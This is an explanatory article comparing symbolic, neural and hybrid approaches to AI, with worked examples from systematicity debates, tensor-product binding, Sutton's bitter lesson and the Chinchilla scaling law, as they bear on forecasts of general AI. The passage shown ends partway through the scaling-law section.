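# Neurosymbolic AI and the dispute over whether general AI needs new ideas or more scaling

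## Neural networks, symbolic AI and the question that divides forecasters

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence is the attempt to build programs that combine a neural network with a symbolic component. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program gives good answers on examples. A symbolic program manipulates symbols, such as words, formulas or the names of objects, using rules that a person can read. Logic, algebra and ordinary computer code all work this way.

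For decades researchers treated neural networks and symbolic AI as rivals. The leading systems today are very large neural networks, and the dispute is now about what, if anything, they lack. Some researchers think larger networks, given more data and computing power, will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Others think something has to be added first, and advocates of neurosymbolic AI say the missing part is symbolic.

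### Symbolic AI and its brittleness

In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense as logical statements. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, from November 2025, gives three of the facts it was meant to hold: every daughter is somebody's child, parents love their children, and people smile when they see someone they love. Suppose a user enters that Ana is Ben's daughter and that Ben sees Ana. The inference engine, the part of the program that applies these facts as rules, uses the first to add "Ana is Ben's child" to its database. The second rule then yields "Ben loves Ana", and the third yields "Ben smiles". Nobody typed in that conclusion, and anyone can check it by reading back through the steps. The same three rules cover every other parent and child without any training examples.

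The problem with such rules is that they have exceptions. Some parents do not love their children, and a father who finds his daughter in a hospital bed does not smile. Each exception needs another rule, which has its own exceptions.

The best-known case is MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that used about 450 rules to advise physicians on blood infections and meningitis. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) explains that each rule had a pattern and an action. When the pattern matched the program's database, MYCIN filled in the variables from the match and carried out the action. Used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease. But if a user entered that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but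 the patient would most likely have died long before. MYCIN's variables covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, and it had no way to represent death. McCarthy called such programs "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually do not indicate when they have reached their limits.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, named a second limit, the labour of entering knowledge by hand. In one of their examples, the sentence "Grebes have small wings" can mean six different things, such as small beside a measuring stick, small for a water bird, or small beside the rest of the grebe's body. Cyc needed a separate relation for each. Lenat bet that both limits would ease as the database grew, because a program could fall back on general knowledge once it had enough, and because a new entry could start as an edited copy of an old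 one. Cyc now holds more than 25 million statements, and other projects have drawn on it, but it has not produced general common sense. Asim Munawar, who directs neurosymbolic research at IBM, told Communications of the ACM that encoding all human knowledge by hand "has been tried and failed". Munawar works on hybrids, so he is objecting to writing the rules by hand and leaves open whether rules are useful.

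### Neural networks, language models and written-out reasoning

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. Training begins with arbitrary weights. The procedure feeds in an example, measures the error of the output with a formula called the loss, and works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that loss. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

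new weight = old weight − (step size × rate at which the loss changes with that weight)

After many millions of such steps, a network can label photographs of cats, although nobody has written a rule for what a cat looks like. This approach suits messy data, where hand-written rules fail. However, what the network learns is stored in weights that no one can read as rules, and its accuracy tends to drop on inputs unlike the training examples.

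A language model is a large network of this kind, trained to predict text. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The surrounding software picks one, appends it and runs the network again. After this initial training, developers usually train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers so that it follows instructions.

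A model that must answer at once can do only a fixed amount of computation before the first word of its answer. It can do more if it first writes out intermediate steps, because each step becomes part of the input for the next. To multiply 17 by 24, it may write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. Since about 2024, developers have trained models specifically to do this. The model generates many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more probable. The resulting text can look just like symbolic working, but the model is still predicting each line, and nothing in the network guarantees that a line follows logically from the one before.

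Developers can therefore scale a system in two ways. They can use more data, parameters (another word for weights) and computing power in training, or they can use more computing power for each answer. The scaling hypothesis, as used here, is the claim that both kinds of scaling, with only incremental improvements to current methods, will lead to general AI.

### From the Logic Theorist to the revival of hybrids

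The two traditions were close at the start. Most accounts trace neural networks to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, which presented its networks as a calculus of logic. In 1955–56, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the first notable symbolic AI program, the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Symbolic methods led the field from then until the 1990s, and their main commercial hope was expert systems such as MYCIN.

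Networks came back in the mid-1980s as connectionism, after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, the method for computing how the loss changes with each weight. Critics immediately replied that networks could not explain why anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". A few groups tried to combine networks with symbolic rules. In 1994, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik built a network from logical rules and extracted rules from it after training. Neither approach achieved what its researchers had hoped for in those years. Then in 2012 Hinton's group used graphics processors to train a much larger network for recognising images, and deep learning, the use of many-layered networks, became the dominant approach to vision, speech and translation. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, followed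 in 2017.

Interest in hybrids revived around 2020. Scientific American, citing a count by Brandon Colelough of the University of Maryland, reports that the rise in papers began in about 2021 and has not slowed.

### Ways of joining the two

Symbolic rules can be built into a neural network's training. In a logic tensor network, every statement gets a truth value between 0 and 1, and the loss grows when the network's outputs make a stated rule less true. For example, the loss would increase if a network that labels traffic lights called the same lamp both red and green. Training discourages such violations but doesn't rule them out, so the finished network may still break the rule.

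In a second arrangement, a neural network generates candidates and a symbolic program searches through or checks them. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, pairs a language model that generates constructions with a deduction engine that works out what follows from them. AlphaGo, the same company's Go program, used a network to pick out promising moves, so its search examined far fewer positions.

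A language model can also call an existing tool. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) give the example of asking ChatGPT for the distance between Chicago and Tokyo. On its own, the model may produce a wrong figure. With the Wolfram Alpha extension, it turns the question into a formal query, and a conventional program looks up the answer.

Finally, a network can write the symbolic part itself. In Program-Aided Language, or PAL, a language model translates a problem into Python code, a computer runs the code, and the model puts the result back into words. The model writes a new program for each problem, whereas Wolfram Alpha is a pre-existing system.

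Henry Kautz, a computer scientist, offered the most widely used classification in a 2020 lecture. It has six types, and the notation shows which part contains or feeds the other:

1. Symbolic Neuro symbolic: symbols go into a network and symbols come out, as in any language model.
2. Symbolic[Neuro]: a symbolic program calls a network, as AlphaGo's search did.
3. Neuro | Symbolic: a network turns raw input into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons about them.
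4. Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro: a symbolic program generates or labels the examples on which a network trains.
5. Neuro_Symbolic, with the second word as a subscript: rules determine the structure of the network, as in logic tensor networks.
6. Neuro[Symbolic]: symbolic reasoning takes place inside a network.

Real systems do not fit neatly into one type. AlphaGeometry's language model was trained on problems generated by a symbolic program, which is Kautz's fourth type. When the system solves a problem, the model and the deduction engine share the work much as in his third type, which PAL also resembles. Tool calls fit least well, because they belong to the last type only if a call to an outside program counts as reasoning inside the network.

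Jiayuan Mao, who did her doctorate at MIT, built a hybrid that illustrates the hoped-for benefit of needing less training data. A network recognises the objects in a scene, and a symbolic procedure answers questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao says in the Scientific American article that a purely neural system needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task, that hers needs a tenth as many, and that with a hundredth it still reaches 92%. But the task involves simple shapes whose relations are easy to state as rules. In *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of work from 2017 to 2024, Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025) warn that researchers in this field often test a new method on toy tasks tailored to it.

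According to the same survey, the term has no clear definition, and authors often apply it to systems without any structured symbolic part. Delvecchio and colleagues reserve it for networks joined to components such as solvers or logical rules. Kautz's first type is far broader and includes every chatbot. Belle and Marcus, who advocate the approach, ask in a footnote whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver, and leave the question open. If it does, coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code are hybrids, and the industry has adopted neurosymbolic AI mostly without noticing. If it does not, the approach remains largely untried at scale.

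### Two claims that often travel together

The claim that general AI needs symbolic components is easily confused with the claim that it needs a new idea, partly because the same people often defend both. A new idea here means an advance on the order of deep learning or the transformer, not a refinement of existing methods.

A forecaster can agree that neural networks need symbolic components and still reject the claim that general AI needs new ideas. Python interpreters, theorem provers and search algorithms already exist, and connecting a language model to them takes engineering but perhaps no discovery. Someone who regards the code interpreter in a commercial chatbot as the needed symbolic component could therefore expect steady progress to general AI along the present path.

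Some researchers also accept the second claim without the first. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), told *Nature*, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". This follows from his "bitter lesson" that general methods which exploit computing power have repeatedly beaten human-designed knowledge. Yet Sutton does not expect larger language models to reach general AI. He wants systems that learn from acting in the world, whereas language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn, and he too thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He proposes world models, networks that learn to predict how a situation will change,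 including in response to an action. Other researchers point to continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after release. Today's models have this ability only in limited forms because their weights normally stay fixed after training.

Belle and Marcus come close to holding both claims. They judge neurosymbolic methods "likely necessary" for progress but "not sufficient on its own", mainly because they think reliable answers about objects require world models. The term is LeCun's, but they expect symbolic structures to supply what he wants a network to learn. Colelough is more specific about what is missing. He says that simply attaching a symbolic engine to a network achieves little, and that the field needs research on how a system monitors its own thinking, so that a "conductor" can decide which method to use when. In his view, AlphaGeometry does this within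 geometry, and a conductor that worked in any domain would be AGI.

The claims are separate, so evidence for one may not affect the other. A language model's failure on a reasoning test suggests that it lacks something, which may be symbols, experience, memory or simply size. If a hybrid succeeds, the combination works on that task, but a larger network might also have succeeded alone.

### Why forecasters care

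Forecasters who accept the scaling hypothesis can estimate when general AI will arrive largely by extrapolation. They pick a measure of capability, fit its growth against time or computing power, and find the year in which the curve crosses the level that counts as general. Much is still open to dispute, including where that level lies and whether chips, electricity and money will keep pace, but most of the inputs can be measured.

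If an idea is missing, systems may keep improving on the chosen measure and still lack what general AI requires. The date then depends on how long it takes to discover the idea and develop it into a working system. Past trends don't predict when a discovery will happen. The missing idea might come next year or in forty years, or it might already be in a paper that nobody has tried at scale. Believing that one is needed therefore makes the range of plausible dates wider, but not necessarily later. The need for symbols alone affects the forecast even less. If existing solvers and interpreters are enough, that need gives no reason to expect general AI later than the trend implies.

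## Theoretical arguments that reasoning needs symbols

Philosophers and psychologists argued about whether thinking requires symbols long before language models existed. Their arguments concern what a neural network can represent and how far it can generalise beyond its training examples. If no network can reason without a separate symbolic component, then scaling up networks alone cannot produce general AI.

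### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematicity

The best-known of these arguments dates from 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn criticised the neural networks of the day as models of the human mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, pointed out that no native speaker of English can say that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. (Their own example had "the girl" in place of Mary.) Someone who learns English from a phrase book could easily be in that position, because it is possible to memorise one sentence without learning the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn used the word "systematic" for abilities that come in related groups like this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

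1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. The pattern is too regular to be an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The only good explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, that each part means the same in both, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement. A system that works this way is a symbol system.
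4. Nothing about neural networks in general requires them to build their representations from shared parts. A network can represent one of the two thoughts and have no means of representing the other.
5. Therefore a network either leaves systematicity unexplained or is systematic because it implements a symbol system.

They took one of their examples from Geoffrey Hinton, who had suggested that a network could represent a person and a role together as one feature, such as "John-agent" for John as the one who loves. In such a network, "John-agent" has no more in common with "John-patient", for John as the one who is loved, than with "has-a-handle". Learning "John-agent" therefore does not give the network "John-patient", or the reverse.

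Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbol system. They denied only that this would give psychology a new theory, since the symbols would explain the thinking and the network would be the hardware. They wanted a system's design to guarantee that it would be systematic, but a network that becomes systematic through training is useful to an AI developer even without that guarantee.

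### Smolensky's tensor products

Connectionists disputed the claim that their networks lacked structure. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that researchers had made many attempts to represent structure in neural networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky made the most fully developed attempt, which he began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

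Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, treated a structure as a set of roles and their fillers. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of agent and Mary the role of patient. In his scheme, a neural network represents each role and each filler as a vector, a list of numbers giving the activity levels of a group of units. The network binds a filler to a role by multiplying each number in one vector by each number in the other, an operation called the tensor product. It represents the whole structure as the sum of these bindings.

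Suppose that John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), agent is (1, 1) and patient is (1, −1). Leaving aside the verb, which would need a binding of its own, the calculation is:

- John as agent: (1×1, 1×1, 2×1, 2×1) = (1, 1, 2, 2)
- Mary as patient: (3×1, 3×−1, 1×1, 1×−1) = (3, −3, 1, −1)
- "John loves Mary", the sum of the two: (4, −2, 3, 1)

The same steps with the roles swapped give (4, 2, 3, −1) for "Mary loves John". If the network only added the vectors for John and Mary, it would get (4, 3) for both sentences and lose the information about who loves whom.

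The network can also work backwards to find the agent in (4, −2, 3, 1). It splits the vector into two pairs. For each pair, it multiplies the numbers by the matching numbers in the agent vector, adds the products and divides by 2, the sum of the squares of the agent vector's numbers. The first pair gives (4 − 2) ÷ 2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2. The result, (1, 2), is John. For the other sentence, the same procedure gives (3, 1), which is Mary.

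In this scheme John has the same vector in both sentences, and any filler can go into any role, so a network that uses it can represent both thoughts. But binding a whole sentence into a further role, as in "Ana thinks that John loves Mary", multiplies the number of units needed. Smolensky showed that a network of fixed size can still hold larger structures, but with a gradual loss of accuracy.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that Smolensky had merely implemented a symbol system, but he rejected that description. He thought a network that only implemented symbolic AI would be "just as brittle" as the original, and he wanted the network to process its vectors by weighing many soft constraints in parallel instead of applying rules step by step. He did agree with the symbolic camp that a connectionism that ignored symbolic structure would probably never get beyond simple cognitive tasks.

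Smolensky's result shows that vectors of numbers can represent the structure of a sentence. But he chose the roles and the binding method himself, so the result is little evidence of whether an ordinary network would learn something similar.

### Marcus on variables

Gary Marcus, who later became a leading advocate of hybrids, focused on training. Anyone who hears "if glork then frum" and then "glork" can infer "frum" without having met either word before. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), Marcus argued that the kind of network then in common use could not extend a rule to arbitrary new items such as these. He developed the argument in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001).

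*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) repeats Marcus's standard example, the identity function f(x) = x. A network receives a four-digit binary number and has to output the same number. Marcus trained it only on even numbers, such as 0010, 1000 and 1010, which all end in 0. It then copied new even numbers correctly but turned 0011 into 0010 and 1111 into 1110. People who see the same examples copy the odd numbers too. Adding hidden layers or hidden units did not help.

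The cause is how training changes weights. Each digit has its own input unit and its own output unit. A weight changes in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from, multiplied by an error signal from the unit it leads to. In an even number the last input unit always has activity 0, so the weights leading out of it never change from their arbitrary starting values. The last output unit should always give 0, and training adjusts the weights leading into it until it does for every example. The other output units learn to copy, but they have separate weights, so what they learn does not carry over to the last one.

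The examples cannot determine which rule is correct, because "copy the number" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0" both fit every even number. People prefer the first rule, but this network has no tendency to treat all four digits alike.

The failure disappears with a different encoding. Suppose a single input unit represents a number by its level of activity, so that six is an activity of 6. One weight connects it to a single output unit, whose activity is weight × input. Training on even numbers reduces the error to zero only when the weight is 1, and the network then copies 7 as accurately as 6. Marcus acknowledges in a footnote that such results depend heavily on how the designer represents the problem. One could also say that a unit which can hold any number is already a variable, and that a connection with weight 1 is a copying operation.

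Another solution keeps the four binary digits but uses the same weights for each. The network learns from the first three positions that 1 goes to 1 and 0 goes to 0, and it applies this to the fourth. Transformers share weights across positions in this way, so Marcus's result does not transfer directly to language models. A token that never appeared in training would pose a related problem, because the model could not have learned weights for it. Language models mostly avoid this by splitting an unfamiliar word such as "blicket" into pieces that appeared in training.

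Marcus argued more broadly that AI needs "the machinery of symbol-manipulation", the only way he knew to handle abstract knowledge reliably. In his account, ordinary software is reliable because it has variables, binds them to values, and applies operations to whatever value a variable currently has. The formula y = x + 2 works for every number, including numbers no one has ever put into it. A trained network approximates a function from examples and may fail on inputs unlike those examples.

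### Hybrids as the first of four steps

Marcus never claimed that symbols alone would be enough. *The Next Decade in AI* proposed four steps towards "robust" AI, by which he meant AI that reliably applies what it knows to a wide range of problems, as an ordinary adult does. He considered this a more modest aim than general AI.

1. **A hybrid architecture.** It combines learning from large amounts of data with operations over variables.
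2. **Large-scale knowledge, some of it abstract and causal.** One of his examples is that if a bottle containing a liquid breaks, some of the liquid will probably escape, whatever the bottle's size or colour and whatever the liquid.
3. **Reasoning.** The system must be able to draw conclusions from that knowledge in situations it has not met before.
4. **Cognitive models.** The system keeps an internal record of the people and things in a situation, their properties and their relations, and updates it as events happen.

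To show why the last step matters, Marcus gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a story about someone who had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them. When asked where the clothes were, it answered "at my mom's house". It named a place, as the question required, but it had not kept track of the clothes. Models have improved enormously since then, so the example is more useful for explaining what he meant by a cognitive model than for describing current systems.

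In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus says that the coding agent Claude Code fulfils the first of this programme's four parts and that the other three will follow in time. On his account, a successful hybrid confirms that symbols help but leaves much work to do before AI is robust. Whether that work needs new ideas or only more engineering is a separate question.

### Chollet on efficiency in learning

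François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, based his criticism on a definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined it as efficiency in acquiring new skills, relative to what a system already knows, how much experience it gets and how different the new tasks are from that experience. In much simplified form:

intelligence ≈ (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience), averaged over many tasks

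Chollet puts knowledge and experience in the denominator because developers can give a system skill at any particular task by programming in the solution or supplying so many examples that almost nothing new is left. A system that has stored the answers to every past examination will do well if the questions come up again, but its score doesn't show how it would cope with an unfamiliar subject. On this definition, adding stored knowledge raises a system's skill without making it better at learning.

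The definition supports the case for symbols only indirectly. It does not mention them, but a rule with variables can be learned from very few examples. A person needs perhaps four examples to learn the identity function and can then apply it to any number.

How well a language model does on Chollet's definition depends on whether one counts its training. A model may work out an unfamiliar task from three examples in its prompt, which seems very efficient, but it can do so only after training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Chollet's definition counts against the model whatever it learned about the task from that text. Defenders of scaling can reply that this training is needed only once, much as evolution was for people, and that a system able to learn every new job quickly would be general AI however inefficient its original training. The definition therefore identifies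 an ability that general AI must have, but it does not prove that scaling cannot provide it. Chollet built the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure that ability.

### Training a network to be systematic

Lake and Baroni (2023) tested Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument directly in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They examined whether training alone could make an ordinary network systematic, and they also measured how systematic people are.

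The researchers invented a small language whose sentences stand for rows of coloured circles. "Dax" meant a red circle and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" meant that the preceding colour appears three times, so "dax fep" was red, red, red. "Kiki" swapped what came before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" was blue, red. Twenty-five participants studied 14 examples and then interpreted 10 new sentences, some of which combined functions such as "fep" and "kiki" into longer sequences than any example had. Their answers were exactly right 80.7% of the time. Many of their mistakes followed a pattern, such as treating each word as the name of one circle.

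The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters and no symbolic component. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar, a procedure they call meta-learning for compositionality. "Dax" might be a colour in one task and a function in the next, so memorising meanings did not help. The network had to infer what each word meant from the examples given in the task and then combine the meanings.

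In the final test, on an unseen grammar, the model from the best of ten training runs answered every question correctly when the researchers took its most probable response. When they sampled from its responses instead, 82.4% were correct, close to the human figure. That similarity is partly due to the training, which included human-like mistakes at about the rate people make them.

The method also helped on SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates commands into actions. In one version, the training data contain a single example of "jump", and the test asks for combinations such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". A transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% of these wrong, while the same kind of transformer got 0.22% wrong after meta-learning. But the meta-trained transformer failed every item in a version of SCAN that required longer outputs than those in training, and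 every item with the three new kinds of sentence structure in COGS, another benchmark.

These results count against the view that a network needs added symbolic machinery to be systematic. They do not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that a network's design fails to guarantee systematicity, because Lake and Baroni say that their network's systematicity came from the data. They also conclude that the network generalises only when the new task as a whole resembles its training tasks. The experiment still used symbols, since a program with explicit rules generated all the training tasks, as in Henry Kautz's fourth type of hybrid.

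Fodor and Pylyshyn treated systematicity as a plain fact about the mind, but people in this experiment were wrong almost a fifth of the time. Those errors may have been lapses of attention in people who had grasped the rules. Even so, a network does not have to be perfectly systematic to match human performance.

### How language models keep track of who did what

Language models do not normally receive Lake and Baroni's special training, but researchers can still examine their internal activity for signs of variable binding, which means linking a name or role to whatever currently fills it.

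In small transformers, binding often depends on an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves what came after it. *Assign and Add* (2026) explains that large models also use this kind of recall. If a text contains "x = 7" and later mentions x, the circuit can retrieve the 7. It would also work for y = 12, so it behaves much like an operation on a variable, although no one programmed it.

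Models also use the order in which things appear. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt where box A contains an apple, box B a banana and box C cherries. When asked for the colour of the fruit in box B, the model represents B as the second box, finds the second fruit and answers "yellow". The representation of "second" does not depend on what is in the box.

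*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that in tests on ten binding tasks, nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters relied not only on position but also on the content of the paired item and on a more direct pointer to the answer. Language models seem to combine several imperfect methods for looking up a variable, whereas an ordinary program needs only one, which works every time.

The models also represent roles such as agent and patient. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) independently varied word order, grammatical construction and who acted on whom. They then trained a probe, a simple formula for reading information out of a model's internal activity, and tested it on pairs of nouns it had not seen. It identified the roles almost perfectly in all three models. This bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about Hinton's features. If each model had unrelated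 features for "doctor-agent" and "teacher-agent", a probe trained on one would not work on the other, so the models must represent the role of agent in a partly similar way for different nouns. A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information it finds.

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) offers weaker evidence. Across 1,000 random programs, the internal states of the model Qwen2.5-7B formed a separate cluster for each of 26 variable names, regardless of the surrounding code. This separation is less impressive because the researchers first selected the 30 dimensions that best predicted the variable's name. The clusters also show only that the model distinguishes x from y, which is necessary but not sufficient for tracking the value of x.

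### Built-in symbols and learned substitutes

The theoretical arguments make a good case that a system capable of general reasoning must be able to recombine parts, mark each part's role, and apply operations to new items. They do not show that a programmer has to supply these abilities. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that networks could implement symbols, and Marcus suggested in 1998 that a network built to do so might escape the limit he had found. In 2020 he wrote that AI must combine deep learning with symbol manipulation "or something like them". Experiments since then indicate that transformers can learn part of what is needed from examples.

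The remaining argument for hybrids is about reliability. A computer's addition routine works on numbers it has never processed because it does not depend on experience. A learned substitute may work on most inputs and fail on unusual ones, as Lake and Baroni's network did with longer outputs. Belle and Marcus point out that large models still have difficulty reasoning reliably with symbols. But this supports giving a model exact tools at least as much as it supports redesigning the model. People, too, use pencil and paper for long calculations. Jiayuan Mao, whose hybrid answers questions about simple shapes, told *Nature* that she hopes systems will eventually invent their own symbols and algorithms. If they did, the distinction between built-in and learned symbols would matter much less.

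The need for symbols will not delay general AI if networks learn good enough substitutes for them as they grow. A delay is more likely if scaling fails to produce the cognitive models in Marcus's programme or the efficient learning that Chollet describes. The theoretical arguments include no estimate of how long either would take to develop.

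## Theoretical arguments for learning at scale

Supporters of scaling have their own theoretical arguments. The best known is Richard Sutton's reading of AI's history, in a short blog essay. Others draw on measurements of how prediction error falls as networks grow, or on proofs about what a transformer can compute.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. He drew this from four cases, including chess and Go. Most chess researchers tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge of Go to avoid search, but this work proved useless once programs searched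 effectively at scale. The programs also learned how promising a position was by playing against themselves.

Speech recognition followed the same pattern. In the 1970s DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a competition in which some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical systems that did much more computation beat those entrants, and deep learning later relied on human knowledge even less. In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs that looked for edges or simple solid shapes. Neural networks that learn their own features later replaced those programs.

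Sutton found that, in each case, building in human knowledge helped at first and pleased the researcher, but progress then leveled off and a method that used more computation overtook the knowledge-based one. He attributes this pattern to the falling price of computing. Researchers who assume that computing power is fixed can improve their systems mainly by adding human knowledge, but far more computing power becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

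The essay is often quoted in favour of neural networks, but Sutton named both search and learning as methods that seem to scale without limit. Search is a symbolic method. A chess program, for example, applies the exact rules of the game to explicit descriptions of the board, and anyone can follow the moves it examined. Sutton, however, uses "symbolic" to mean systems that depend on knowledge people have put in. He contrasted these with search and learning, which he grouped together as general-purpose methods, when he spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton*.

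This difference in usage explains part of the dispute over hybrids. Sutton told *Nature* that adding a symbolic element, which he described as "more manually crafted", was probably a mistake. Scientific American reports that his critics point to Stockfish, the strongest chess program now available, which uses a neural network together with a symbolic tree of legal moves. Stockfish is a good counterexample to the view that networks need no symbolic component, but it doesn't contradict Sutton's essay, because it combines learning with search.

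The essay's argument rests on cases that Sutton chose, a common weakness of arguments from cases. They also come from fields where success is easy to score, such as winning a game or transcribing a sentence correctly. The winning systems also kept some human knowledge. Sutton mentions that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image and so builds in a designer's assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. He told Patel that the lesson is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history", and that what held for 70 years need not hold for the next 70.

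Even if the pattern continues, it indicates where progress will come from but not when. The same approach took two decades longer to succeed in Go than in chess.

### Why Sutton doubts language models

Many people cite the bitter lesson as a reason to keep enlarging language models. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called the models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation by absorbing the internet. But the internet consists of human knowledge and is finite, so he expects systems that gather their own experience to overtake language models, which would repeat the pattern of his four cases.

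Sutton also objects that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, whereas an agent that acts in the world can predict what will happen and then find out whether it was right. The model's weights don't change even if a user's reply is completely unexpected. Patel countered that developers now give models a goal by training them on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and that a language model might be a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that mathematics means working out the consequences of given assumptions, while facts about the physical world have to come from experience. He agreed that nothing rules out starting from a language model in principle, but said that beginning with human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad" in practice.

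"Always" is too strong. Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws*, point to AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft. It first learned from nearly a million recorded games by strong human players. A version without the human strategies played far worse, below the level of human amateurs. Velasquez and colleagues concede that longer training might have closed the gap. AlphaStar also supports Patel's proposal to start from a language model more than it supports adding symbols, because the recordings were examples for a network to imitate, with no rules attached.

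According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton holds that discovery takes three steps: producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. A model that only generates text lacks the second step. However, he counts AlphaProof, which proves theorems, and the coding agent Claude Code among the systems capable of "true discovery", because checking a proof step or running a program's tests gives a definite result. Those checks are symbolic. Sutton apparently accepts exact checking as long as nobody writes the answers in by hand, a position that would satisfy many advocates of hybrid systems.

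The lesson therefore does not imply the scaling hypothesis. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that AI does need "fancy algorithms", provided they improve with more computation. In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed and look for such algorithms. He wrote in the announcement that deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines his proposed design, in which every component continues to learn during use, each weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps forming new abstractions from its experience.

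He believes an idea is missing, but he does not think human-level AI is necessarily far off. IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, a Japanese-language profile from the year he received the Turing Award, gives his odds of AI reaching human-level intelligence as one in four within 5 years and one in two within 15. He said in the same interview that breakthroughs were still necessary.

### What a scaling law predicts

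The bitter lesson is a generalisation in words. A scaling law is a formula fitted to measurements. Researchers train many networks of different sizes on different amounts of text, record the loss of each, and fit a curve. The most influential fit is that of Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models. Their formula is:

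L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss. For each token in a text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then the negative of its natural logarithm. L is the average of these numbers, so a lower L means better prediction.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly.
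- A and α determine how much loss comes from the network's limited size, and how quickly that part shrinks as N grows.
- B and β do the same for the limited amount of data.

The 2022 constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They are now of historical interest, since they depend on the network design and the training text of the time, but they show how the formula works. DeepMind had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The team then built Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data (70 billion and 1.4 trillion). Training cost is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two needed similar amounts of computing power. The formula gives:

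- Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99
- Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

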